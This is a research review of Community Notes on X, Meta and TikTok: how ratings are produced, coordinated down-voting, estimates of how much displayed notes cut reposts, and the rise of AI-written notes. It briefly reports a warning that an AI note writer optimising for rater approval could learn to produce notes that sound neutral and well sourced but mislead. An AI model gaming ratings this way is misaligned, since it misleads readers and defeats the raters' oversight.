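One reason agreement tracks accuracy may be that raters with different views accept some of the same sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes, using lists of known websites and GPT-4o. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes with helpful status and 1% among notes that raters had judged unhelpful. Notes were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check when the post belonged to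 a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, which is hard to refute from scratch in a few lines.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checkers. "Heavily" seems too strong when 7% of notes cite fact-checkers, although that figure misses notes citing a newspaper that drew on a fact-check. De la Fuente and colleagues report findings by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, that fact-checkers were the third most cited kind of source and that notes linking to them appeared 90 minutes earlier on average. Cutting fact-checkers' funding would probably make some notes worse and slower, particularly on health and conspiracy theories, and leave most others much the same.

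Helpfulness ratings could also become a worse guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that a writer who aims for high ratings may learn to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but mislead, a danger that grows when AI writes the notes. X staff helped write the warning, so it is fair to read it as an acknowledgement that the algorithm rewards something other than truth.

### Notes that confirm a post

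A contributor can also classify a post as "not misleading" and explain why in a note. X shows these notes to other raters but never to readers, even if both camps rate them highly.

X originally assigned these notes a status as it did any other note. It stopped in March 2022, saying that raters often rejected them with the tag "Tweet doesn't need a note". It revised the rating form that October and resumed assigning statuses more broadly in November, but did not allow these notes to reach helpful status. According to its documentation, X plans to allow this eventually.

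Wack and Warren found the restriction in X's public code as it stood in August 2026. The two rules that promote notes to display skip any note that classifies the post as not misleading. The rules that reject notes do cover these confirming notes, and one of them applies only to confirming notes. A confirming note can therefore be rejected but not promoted to display.

Contributors write confirming notes anyway, and these make up 19.6% of the 3.1 million notes in the October 2026 data. On the posts that users had asked Grok about, contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes, and 60.6% of the ratings on these were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post. Across all of X, however, confirming notes have rated a few points below flagging notes since 2023, so there is no general sign that raters prefer them.

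The original reason for the pause also looks weak. In 2022, raters tagged the note as unnecessary in 11.2% of "not helpful" ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for flagging notes. A better argument for caution is that a visible confirmation might lend credibility to a post that is literally true but misleading in context. Wack and Warren recommend testing this. For now, notes can affect the link between a claim's truth and its spread only by acting on posts that contributors call misleading, so any benefit to true posts must be indirect.

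### Very active raters and organised voting

Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings from January 2021 to December 2025. A fifth of raters supplied about 80% of them. The busiest raters returned to the same authors' posts far more often than expected by chance, and they were more polarised than others. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth leaned Republican.

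Nudo and colleagues measured polarisation by inferring each rater's politics from whether the rater approved of notes criticising Republicans' or Democrats' posts. By this measure, someone who judged every note correctly would look partisan if one side posted more falsehoods. The researchers themselves call the measure a proxy for political bias.

Researchers reran X's public algorithm without the most active raters. Removing ten people, out of about 1.3 million, caused 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) to lose helpful status. When they removed the top 10,000, the set of notes with "not helpful" status overlapped only 69% with the original. The simulations probably overstate how much a few people can change on the live platform, because they reopened older notes that X would have locked. Removing the same number of ratings at random might also have changed the status of many borderline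 notes, so the result is better evidence that the system is fragile than that partisans control it.

The fragility comes from requiring both camps to approve a note. This stops one camp from getting a bad note displayed alone, but it also lets a few members of the smaller camp block a note. In the toy example, if five of the opponents who rated the plain note helpful switch to "not helpful", its average rating falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. But the opponents' average drops to 0.55, the helpfulness score drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and X stops displaying the note. If five supporters switched instead, the score would be about 0.47 and X would still display it.

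There is some evidence that people organize others to rate notes unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The operator of a Telegram channel then urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, since notes often lose their status without one. But journalism researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals on that channel and another.

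X has added a test to counter coordinated rating. When a note is about to become helpful, the test checks whether randomly sampled raters score it significantly lower. This should help against groups that vote a bad note up, but it does little to protect a good note that a group has voted down, because that note is no longer about to become helpful. The minimum wait and the higher threshold for notes that attract "incorrect" ratings have the same bias, since they make bad notes harder to display but also reduce the number of good notes displayed.

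### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As on X, people who have disagreed in the past must agree that a note is helpful before it is shown. Meta's *Community Notes*, a policy page updated in September 2026, describes several differences from X. Raters choose only between "helpful" and "not helpful", and their votes count once they have submitted ten ratings. Every note must include a link. The author of a post can ask for different contributors to review the note again, and it stays up in the meantime. A note doesn't reduce a post's distribution, so it can slow the spread of a false claim only by changing what readers do.

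Meta still publishes notes only in the United States. It has begun testing the feature in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors. It plans to keep its fact-checking partners in those countries until it is confident enough to publish notes there.

The available figures for Meta date from September 2025, when, according to de la Fuente and colleagues, a Meta executive said that more than 70,000 active contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6% of them. That is about 900 notes across three very large platforms. As of December 2025, neither Meta nor TikTok had released its algorithm or its data on notes and ratings, so outsiders could not run the kind of tests that Wack and Warren or Nudo and colleagues ran on X.

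TikTok's version, Footnotes, adds notes to short videos. *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (Presser, 2025) reports that nearly 80,000 people had qualified as contributors when Footnotes opened to US users in July 2025. TikTok (2025) describes the scoring as a bridge-based system inspired by the open-source one that other platforms use. TikTok kept its fact-checking partnerships and presented Footnotes as an addition to them. Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reports that the notes don't affect how TikTok ranks a video.

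TikTok's US service has since come under new US-based ownership. Its plans for the November 2026 midterms included closer monitoring of false information and an in-app centre for authoritative election information (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*). TikTok does both itself, without waiting for contributors to agree.

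## Do displayed notes slow the spread of misleading posts?

Once X displays a note on a post, people repost it about half as much as they otherwise would have. But over the post's life, the note prevents only about 12% to 16% of reposts, because most reposts happen before the note appears. These figures come from posts on X between late 2022 and mid-2024, when volunteers wrote the notes, and they are the baseline for judging notes that AI writes faster.

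### Why the effect is hard to measure

If the insulin post gets a note ten hours after it goes up and hardly anyone is reposting it a day later, the note may have had no effect, since most posts fade within a day. Comparing the post with others that never got a note isn't much more reliable, because noted posts differ from the rest to begin with. Contributors tend to check accounts with many followers, and X displays a note only when raters from both camps approve of it.

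X could remove these differences by hiding notes from a random group of users, but the two groups would then affect each other. When someone sees a note and decides not to repost, fewer of their followers see the post, including followers in the group without notes. The experiment can therefore measure how a note changes one person's decision, but not how far the post would have spread if nobody had seen the note.

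Slaughter and colleagues addressed both problems with synthetic controls. They tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023, checking each post's counts every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison out of "donor" posts, whose proposed notes X never displayed:

expected reposts without the note = w₁ × (reposts of donor 1) + w₂ × (reposts of donor 2) + …

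They chose the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, to make the weighted average match the noted post's history as closely as possible for up to 12 hours before the note appeared. They matched on views, replies, likes, reposts, the author's follower count and the shape of the cascade, then used a regression to correct for imperfect matches.

For example, suppose the insulin post had 1,000 reposts when its note appeared, and two donors that had been growing in a similar way had 800 and 1,200. With a weight of one-half each, the donors also average 1,000. If that average rises by 400 over the next two days and the insulin post gains only 220, the note prevented an estimated 180 reposts, or 45% of the 400 expected without it. The method compares each post's total reposts, so this estimate includes reposts that never happened because someone earlier in the chain decided not to share.

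### What happens after a note appears

Slaughter and colleagues estimated these average effects 48 hours after a note appeared, by which time most posts have finished spreading:

| Measure | Reduction after the note | Reduction over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

PNAS published a *Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026) in March. The figures above match the preprint as revised that month. The first preprint, *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (2025), gave similar estimates, including a 45.7% fall in reposts.

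The main weakness of the method is that donor posts may be less clearly false than noted ones. If blatant falsehoods fade faster even without notes, the estimated effect of notes is too high. Slaughter and colleagues checked this by using only donors whose proposed notes had scored well, and separately by matching posts on the meaning of their text. Neither check changed their conclusions. They also treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as expected, since the note was not yet displayed.

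Other researchers got similar results with different methods. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 tweets whose notes scored just above X's display threshold with 711 whose notes fell just short. The two groups of notes should be nearly equal in quality, but only those above the threshold were visible. Displaying a note cut subsequent retweets by 49%. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) matched noted posts with similar unnoted ones from October 2022 to June 2024 and found a reduction of 61%. Its estimates for the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied ranged from 46% to 55%. Much of the difference between those two studies therefore seems to come from notes becoming more effective over time.

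Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues attribute the fall in reposts to users' own choices, since X's published recommendation algorithm does not demote noted posts. They cite Meta's claim that labelling and demoting false posts together cut later sharing by about 80%. Although this is the company's own figure, it suggests that a note alone achieves much of what a note plus demotion would.

Notes reduce reposts, but their effect on belief is less clear. Some users may still believe the post but not repost it because they don't want to be seen endorsing it. X's internal analysis found that people were less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post when they saw a note with it. But Slaughter and colleagues point out that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first, and notes reduce views far less than they reduce reposts.

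### Why notes produce shallower cascades

Notes also make repost cascades shallower. The longest chain of reposts averaged 15.9 steps on noted posts, compared with an expected 16.6 without notes. The overall difference is small, but after notes appeared, they cut further growth in depth by 40%. Smaller cascades are normally shallower, so Slaughter and colleagues compared noted posts with synthetic controls that had gained a similar number of reposts. The noted posts' cascades were equally broad but still shallower.

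By contrast, the difference between true and false news almost disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of equal size. If a note made everybody less likely to repost by the same proportion, cascades of equal size should still look alike. The shallower cascades suggest that notes affect people more when they receive a post through a chain of reposts than when they receive it directly from the author.

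Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found more direct evidence in a sample of reposters. Notes cut reposting by 68% among people who had never interacted with the post's author and by 59% among those who had. An author's regular audience may share the author's views or feel loyal to them. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) suggests that followers stay loyal after a public correction. Notes also worked less well on posts from verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and on posts about health or politics.

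Left-leaning and right-leaning reposters in the sample responded almost identically to notes, as did people with high and low previous exposure to misinformation. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut reposts of right-leaning posts by 55% and of left-leaning posts by 42%. They also found larger effects for notes in simple language and for notes of two or three sentences. These are only correlations, but a note writer could easily test them.

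### How much delay costs

The gap between 46.1% and 11.6% depends on when notes appear. If f is the share of a post's expected reposts that are still to come when the note is displayed, then:

reduction over the post's life = f × reduction after the note

Without a note, the average noted post would have had 2,234 reposts. About 1,670 of them had already happened when the note appeared, and the note prevented 259 of the remaining 560 or so. The note therefore cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because only about a quarter of the total would have come after it appeared.

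The same note would have cut the post's lifetime reposts by 23% if it had appeared with half of them still to come, and by 35% with three-quarters still to come. A note displayed at the same moment as the post would have cut them by at most 46%, unless early notes worked better than late ones.

Notes seem to work better when they appear sooner. Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column below is calculated from the other two percentages.

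| Time from post to note | Reposts prevented after the note | Reposts prevented over the post's life | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

A note in the slowest group does almost nothing to limit a post's spread and may draw attention to an old post. After these notes appeared, views were 13.6% higher than expected and replies were 27% higher, although likes and reposts were still lower.

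The other two studies show the same gap. Renault and colleagues estimated that notes reduced total retweets by 16% to 21%, depending on the method. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated an average lifetime reduction of 14.9%, which again implies that about a quarter of reposts were still to come when notes appeared. That average gives every post equal weight. Posts with notes averaged 1,792 reposts, against a predicted 2,222 without notes, a reduction of 19%. This figure is probably higher than 14.9% because X displayed notes sooner on widely seen posts, as Renault and colleagues also found.

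Half of the reposts that a noted post received in its first 36 hours came within about six hours, but the median note took 18 hours to appear. Only about one helpful note in seven appeared before the typical post had received half of those reposts. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues simulated displaying every note two hours after the post and found that this reduced lifetime spread by 52%. This estimate is an extrapolation, because X displayed only 5% of the notes in their data within four hours. Still, displaying notes earlier would almost certainly reduce spread more. In the same simulation, notes displayed after 24 hours had no significant effect.

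Much of the delay comes before anyone has written a note. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that had received displayed notes. They used Claude 4.5 to label 50,000 replies according to whether they challenged the post with reasons or evidence, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. The median post received its first such reply within six minutes, but contributors took a median of 9.7 hours to write the first note. The replies were classified as attempts to correct the post, whether or not the correction was right. Faster writing, including by AI, could remove much of the first ten hours, but collecting ratings for the note would still take time.

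### X's own experiment and the roll-out study

Two other results seem to conflict with a halving of reposts. During the programme's pilot phase, X ran an A/B test in which some users saw notes and a control group did not. Wojcik and colleagues reported in 2022 that notes made users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. X did the work internally and has not released the data.

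The test measured what people did when they saw a post, while the later studies counted all the reposts the post received. Dividing reposts by views in Slaughter and colleagues' figures gives a rough comparison. After a note appeared, reposts were 54% of their expected level and views were 86.5%, so reposts per view fell by about 38%. Likes per view fell by about 35%. Both figures are only slightly above X's range, and the rest of the fall in reposts comes from fewer people seeing the post.

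The hour-by-hour estimates of Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues fit this explanation. Notes cut reposts by 36% in the first hour and by 67% in the twelfth. The early drop mostly reflects individual decisions not to repost, while the later drop also includes reposts lost because nobody passed the story on to people who would have reposted it.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) examined tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide in December 2022. The study found no evidence that either step reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets.

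One would expect much of this even if notes halve later reposts, because X displays notes on only a minority of misleading posts, and usually late. In the later data of Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, about 15% of the posts with proposed notes had one displayed. If those posts were of average popularity and each lost 15% of its reposts, reposts across the whole group would fall by little more than 2%. Retweet counts vary so much between posts that a 2% change would be very difficult to detect.

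Coverage cannot fully explain the null result, because the roll-out study also compared tweets just above and just below the threshold for displaying a note and again found no reduction in engagement. Renault and colleagues object that this comparison used each tweet's final retweet total, which includes retweets from before the note appeared. That meant the study had to detect an effect of perhaps 10% or 15% rather than 50%. Notes were also slower and less effective in the programme's first months. The null result is therefore good evidence that the early programme had no large effect on engagement with misleading posts, but weak evidence about what a note does once people can see it.

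The two teams seem to have settled the disagreement themselves. Renault and both of his co-authors later joined three of the four researchers from the roll-out study to write the 2026 paper with Pilarski that found the 61% reduction. Its agreement with the earlier paper by Renault and colleagues is therefore not fully independent confirmation. Slaughter's team worked separately and used a different method, so its figures are the better check.

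### The posts that never get a note

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues call their 14.9% reduction a "system-wide" effect, but it covers only posts on which X displayed a note. Nobody outside X knows what share of all misleading posts those make up. Slaughter and colleagues say finding out would require access to every post on the platform and a reliable way to identify the misleading ones.

The available samples suggest that only a small share of misleading posts display notes. In Wack and Warren's data, X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If a note cuts a post's lifetime reposts by 11.6%, notes would have prevented about 0.8% of the false posts' reposts and 0.2% of the true posts' reposts. This would raise a truth-spread link of 1 to about 1.006. If every note had appeared after two hours and cut reposts by 52%, as in the simulation,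 the link would be about 1.03.

This calculation combines data from different years and assumes that noted posts are no more popular than others. Notes tend to go to widely seen posts, so the true figure is probably higher. But the estimate would have to be several times too low for notes to make a large difference to how widely false posts spread on X overall. It also shows that adding notes faster would achieve little unless more false posts received them.

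Notes are particularly ineffective during breaking news. Only a tenth of the false hurricane claims that de la Fuente and colleagues sampled received a note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. A note that late prevents at most around 4% of a post's reposts, so notes may have prevented less than half a percent of the reposts of those claims.

X has since started to attach a note automatically to other posts that contain the same image or link. This could improve coverage and speed, because a recycled image can carry its correction from the start. Partial coverage could also do harm that none of these studies can detect. If notes produce the implied-truth effect found with warning labels, where people judge unlabelled posts to be more accurate, they would help posts without notes to spread. The donor posts used for comparison would then receive extra reposts, and the estimated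 benefit of notes would be too high.

### What corrected authors do next

A note can lead an author to delete the post. Renault and colleagues found that authors deleted 15.8% of tweets whose notes scored just above the threshold, compared with 8.6% of those whose notes scored just below. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues report that a displayed note raises the odds of deletion by 94%, which is about the same effect. They found no similar jump in account suspensions or protected posts, so X does not appear to have been punishing the authors. The University of Rochester describes a study with a smaller estimate, in which authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with non-public ones.

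Notes also reduce reposts slightly by leading some users to delete their posts. By Renault and colleagues' figures, a note leads to about seven extra deletions per 100 posts. If users deleted those posts as soon as the note appeared, this would prevent only about another 1% of lifetime reposts, since most reposting is over by then.

A larger benefit would come from authors becoming more careful. About a third of the accounts that receive notes have them on more than one post, and these accounts receive three-quarters of all the notes in the data of *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues). The study, first posted in August 2026, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared and compared them with accounts that wrote similar posts whose proposed notes X never displayed.

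After receiving their first note, authors published about as many original posts as before. The estimated change was −0.1%, with a confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.6%, so even a modest fall is unlikely. The researchers also found no significant overall change in the number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading. Authors did not post less after later notes either.

After the first note, posting rose by 10.2% among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts the GPT model had rated most misleading. Weaker evidence suggests that these accounts also published 8.3% more misleading posts. The rise in posting also appeared under a second statistical method and persisted after a correction for testing many subgroups, so it is probably not due to chance, but judging how much of it was misleading content depends on the GPT ratings.

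If the 8.3% increase is real, it could outweigh the benefit of the note for these accounts. An author who publishes ten misleading posts in four weeks would publish almost one more, while the note would reduce one post's reposts by only about an eighth. The noted post is probably more popular than the extra one, which improves the comparison but doesn't necessarily make it favourable.

Authors may also change their behavior in ways the study did not measure, because it counted only original posts. Chuai, Renault and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which researchers directly corrected users who had shared false political news. The users' original posts did not change, but their later reposts were lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic.

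## What changes when AI writes the notes?

AI accounts wrote more than half of the community notes that X displayed in June 2026. Raters like these notes at least as much as human-written ones, and X now displays far more notes than it did before AI could write them. But volunteers still have to rate every note, so their time now limits the programme more than the supply of notes does. Nobody seems to have measured how AI-written notes affect reposts.

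### Which posts AI accounts can annotate

X admitted its first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes, on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme works. Members of the team that runs the programme wrote the paper, and most of its measurements cover June 2026.

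Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can connect an AI writer through an X account that isn't already a contributor. X first checks 50 test notes, of which at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A small language model called ClaimOpinion also predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful, based on whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

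Human contributors can annotate any post, but AI writers must choose from lists that X compiles from users' requests and questions. The shortest list gains about 430 posts a day, all with several requests for a note. The longest gains about 24,000 and includes posts with much weaker signals. One reader asking Grok whether the insulin story is true could be enough to put the post on the longest list. The median post reaches that list when it is about three hours old, compared with ten hours for the shortest list. Only AI writers with a good record can use the longer lists.

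X also limits how many notes an AI account can write. The limit depends mainly on the account's hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X displays minus the number that raters reject, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

Under these rules, AI writers have no reason to confirm that a true post is accurate. They can classify a post as not misleading, according to X's developer guide, but X never displays such notes, so writing them would tend to lower their hit rate.

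### How an AI writer produces a note

Li and Bakker built a fairly simple AI note writer. Grok-4-fast searches the web and X for evidence about a post, and GPT-5-mini decides whether the post needs a note. It skipped 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it drafts a note, and the system checks the note's links, length and ClaimOpinion score before submitting it.

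The Community Writer, which X's own team runs, is much more selective. During four weeks in June 2026, about 683,000 posts appeared on the longest list. A model that predicts whether a post will end up with a displayed note kept about 117,000 of them. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained to write notes, drafted notes for about 77,000. Other models then discarded most of the drafts. The system submitted notes on about 9,000 posts, and X displayed notes on 946. Another model checks the ratings of submitted notes every minute and deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

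Volunteers still decide which notes X displays. Miller and colleagues call it a founding principle that users, not the platform or an AI, have this power. But raters' preferences also shape the notes before anyone rates them, because X's team trained the special version of Grok and several of the filters on what raters had liked. One filter compares images in the post with those in the cited source, but the Community Writer is mostly designed to produce notes that raters will approve. The warning by Li, De and colleagues about well-rated but misleading notes therefore applies to it.

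### Notes that AI and volunteers write together

X added Collaborative Notes in February 2026. When an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts one, other contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts.

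Revised notes scored higher for helpfulness than their first drafts. Revisions that adopted a challenge to the draft's main claim gained about 0.085 more than other revisions, a large difference given that the threshold for display is 0.40. Yet X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone.

One reason is that each revised version starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. The posts may also be harder to write notes for, since 76.5% of those with a collaborative note had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over between versions, which seems sensible as long as the revision hasn't changed what the note claims.

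### Li and Bakker's field test

The most careful comparison of AI and human notes comes from Li and Bakker. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. In total, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings and are shown more prominently. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

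This matters because the bridging algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty is equivalent to about nine extra ratings of zero. A note that would score 0.50 on its ratings alone gets 0.355 after 22 ratings and 0.425 after 51, so X would display it only in the second case.

To remove this difference, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and ran the scoring algorithm again. That left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes now scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With so few ratings left, only 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes reached helpful status, a difference that was not significant.

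The AI notes also did better across the full set of ratings. The average AI note got a "helpful" rating from 80% of its left-leaning raters, 90% of its centrist raters and 73% of its right-leaning raters. For human notes, the figures were 68%, 77% and 67%.

Other comparisons show a smaller advantage or none. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. When Li and Bakker compared X's actual scores for notes on the same post and weighted every post equally, AI notes won only 46% of the time, though those scores still include the penalty for having few ratings. When the two notes appeared within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human ones. Raters therefore seem to have found AI notes about as good as human ones, or slightly better. Newer models may do better, since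 GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast were small, cheap models even at the time.

The AI notes' higher ratings do not show that they were more accurate. The closest measure of accuracy is how often raters with reservations about a note tagged it "incorrect", and those rates were about equal (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones). The AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, with more links to outlets such as Reuters and fewer to posts on X. Their ratings advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories and negligible on AI-generated images and videos, which the AI writer had no special tools to detect.

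### Why the published figures disagree

Spence Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, found the opposite pattern in display rates. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

Much of the gap probably comes from comparing notes on different kinds of posts. AI accounts could annotate only posts that users had already flagged, while people could write notes on any post. The human notes that Li and Bakker studied were all on flagged posts, and X displayed 18.0% of them, the same rate that R Street found for AI notes. R Street's human total also includes notes that classify a post as not misleading. X never displays these notes, which made up 17.6% of human notes and none of the AI notes. Leaving them out raises the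 human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%.

Estimates of AI's share of notes differ mainly because the share has grown so fast. They also differ because some researchers count all proposed notes, while others count only displayed ones. The table adds figures from Columbia Journalism Review and from Indicator, a news site that covers online deception.

| Source | Period | AI share of proposed notes | AI share of displayed notes |
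|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Autumn 2025 | – | 5–10% (eight accounts) |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | – | 50.3% (eight accounts) |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | 41% (Community Writer only) | 52% (Community Writer only) |

R Street's average also hides rapid growth within its own period, from 0.2% of proposed notes in September to 12.7% in March.

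Reports also differ on who runs the AI writers. Indicator described a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street wrote that small operators, often individuals, had deployed the most productive writers, and it used this to argue against state regulation of AI. But it acknowledged that it could not determine who ran the accounts. By June, most of the notes shown to readers came from an AI writer that X's own team runs from several accounts. That writer follows the same quotas as other AI writers and its code is public, but X also sets the rules for notes.

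### Raters' time is the bottleneck

A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X can display it. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that met all of X's main requirements except the helpfulness score. A third of them would pass if further ratings were as favourable as the ones they already had. But 69% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

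AI notes seem to use raters' time more efficiently than human notes. R Street counted 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes from 22% of ratings, which implies that other writers' notes took nearly four times as many ratings per displayed note. These ratios probably overstate the difference. Widely seen notes can keep collecting ratings after X displays them, and R Street's human figure includes ratings of notes that X would never display. Part of the Community Writer's advantage comes from deleting weak notes early, which human writers could do too.

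AI writers also waste raters' time by correcting posts that need no correction. In R Street Institute's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason for 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on these ratings of AI notes. One AI note correctly said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's AI writer also sometimes treated jokes and opinions as factual claims.

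Up to March 2026, AI notes showed little sign of having slowed the rating of human ones. Human and AI notes that reached a verdict took a median of about six hours to do so, and that time was falling. But AI wrote only about an eighth of the notes proposed that month, and the pressure on raters has grown much since.

R Street wants X to send raters first to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would lead X to display about 6,200 more notes. This assumes the neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict, 89% of which were rated helpful. But raters may have skipped many of the neglected notes because they weren't very useful. Giving priority to established writers would also favour X's own AI over new human contributors.

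R Street also proposes adding AI raters trained to represent different political views, with their votes counting for less than people's. These raters would save time but might add little independent checking, because the Community Writer already filters its drafts with a model that predicts how people will rate them. An AI rater trained on the same past ratings would probably approve most of the drafts that pass this filter.

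Laprevotte would change the display rule instead. X would display a note once its ratings were at least as strong as those of several previously displayed notes on eight measures of support and opposition. A note would not qualify if any rejected note had equally strong ratings, or if one more strongly opposed rater would make it fail. Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It selected 75.4% of the notes that X displayed, a median of 0.9 hours sooner, and 35,945 that X had not displayed. Raters found these additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm selected. This looks like the most promising of the three proposals because it needs no extra ratings, but a replay can't show how people would try to exploit the new rule.

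### Will people keep writing notes?

AI has extended coverage, but some of the posts it covers would presumably have received a human note anyway. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI notes and felt no need to write their own. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

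The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between early September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and late September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of the displayed notes by then, the number from everyone else had fallen by about 11%. So AI notes seem to have mostly added to human notes and replaced a few.

People have kept proposing notes as AI output has grown, writing between 54,000 and 70,000 a month, according to R Street. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts. If those were 41% of all proposed notes, other writers, some of them AI, proposed nearly 60,000 in four weeks.

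Note writers were already becoming less likely to stay before AI arrived. According to Indicator, 63% of those who joined in the first half of 2023 were still there six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024. Indicator also reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025, though the number writing in Japanese grew.

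*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that researchers know little about why people write notes that will probably never appear. Laprevotte cites earlier research that offers one clue: authors whose first note reaches helpful status are far more likely to write again. Success may encourage them, or people who write good first notes may be keener to begin with. If success does encourage them, an AI writer that gets to the easy posts first could drive newcomers away. X could test this by delaying AI notes for an hour on a random set of posts and seeing whether more new authors returned.

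Losing human writers would matter even if AI could replace most of their notes. Miller and colleagues say that people often do well on topics that change quickly or require nuanced knowledge. The programme could lose raters too, since everyone who writes notes starts by rating them. Some contributors have already objected to AI's role, in 4.8% of the suggestions on collaborative notes.

### The effect on reposts

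No study seems to have measured whether AI-written notes reduce reposts. R Street had no engagement data, De and colleagues leave the question to future work, and X's team reports how many people view the notes but not what they do next. The best available estimate comes from assuming that an AI note works as well as a human note displayed at the same time.

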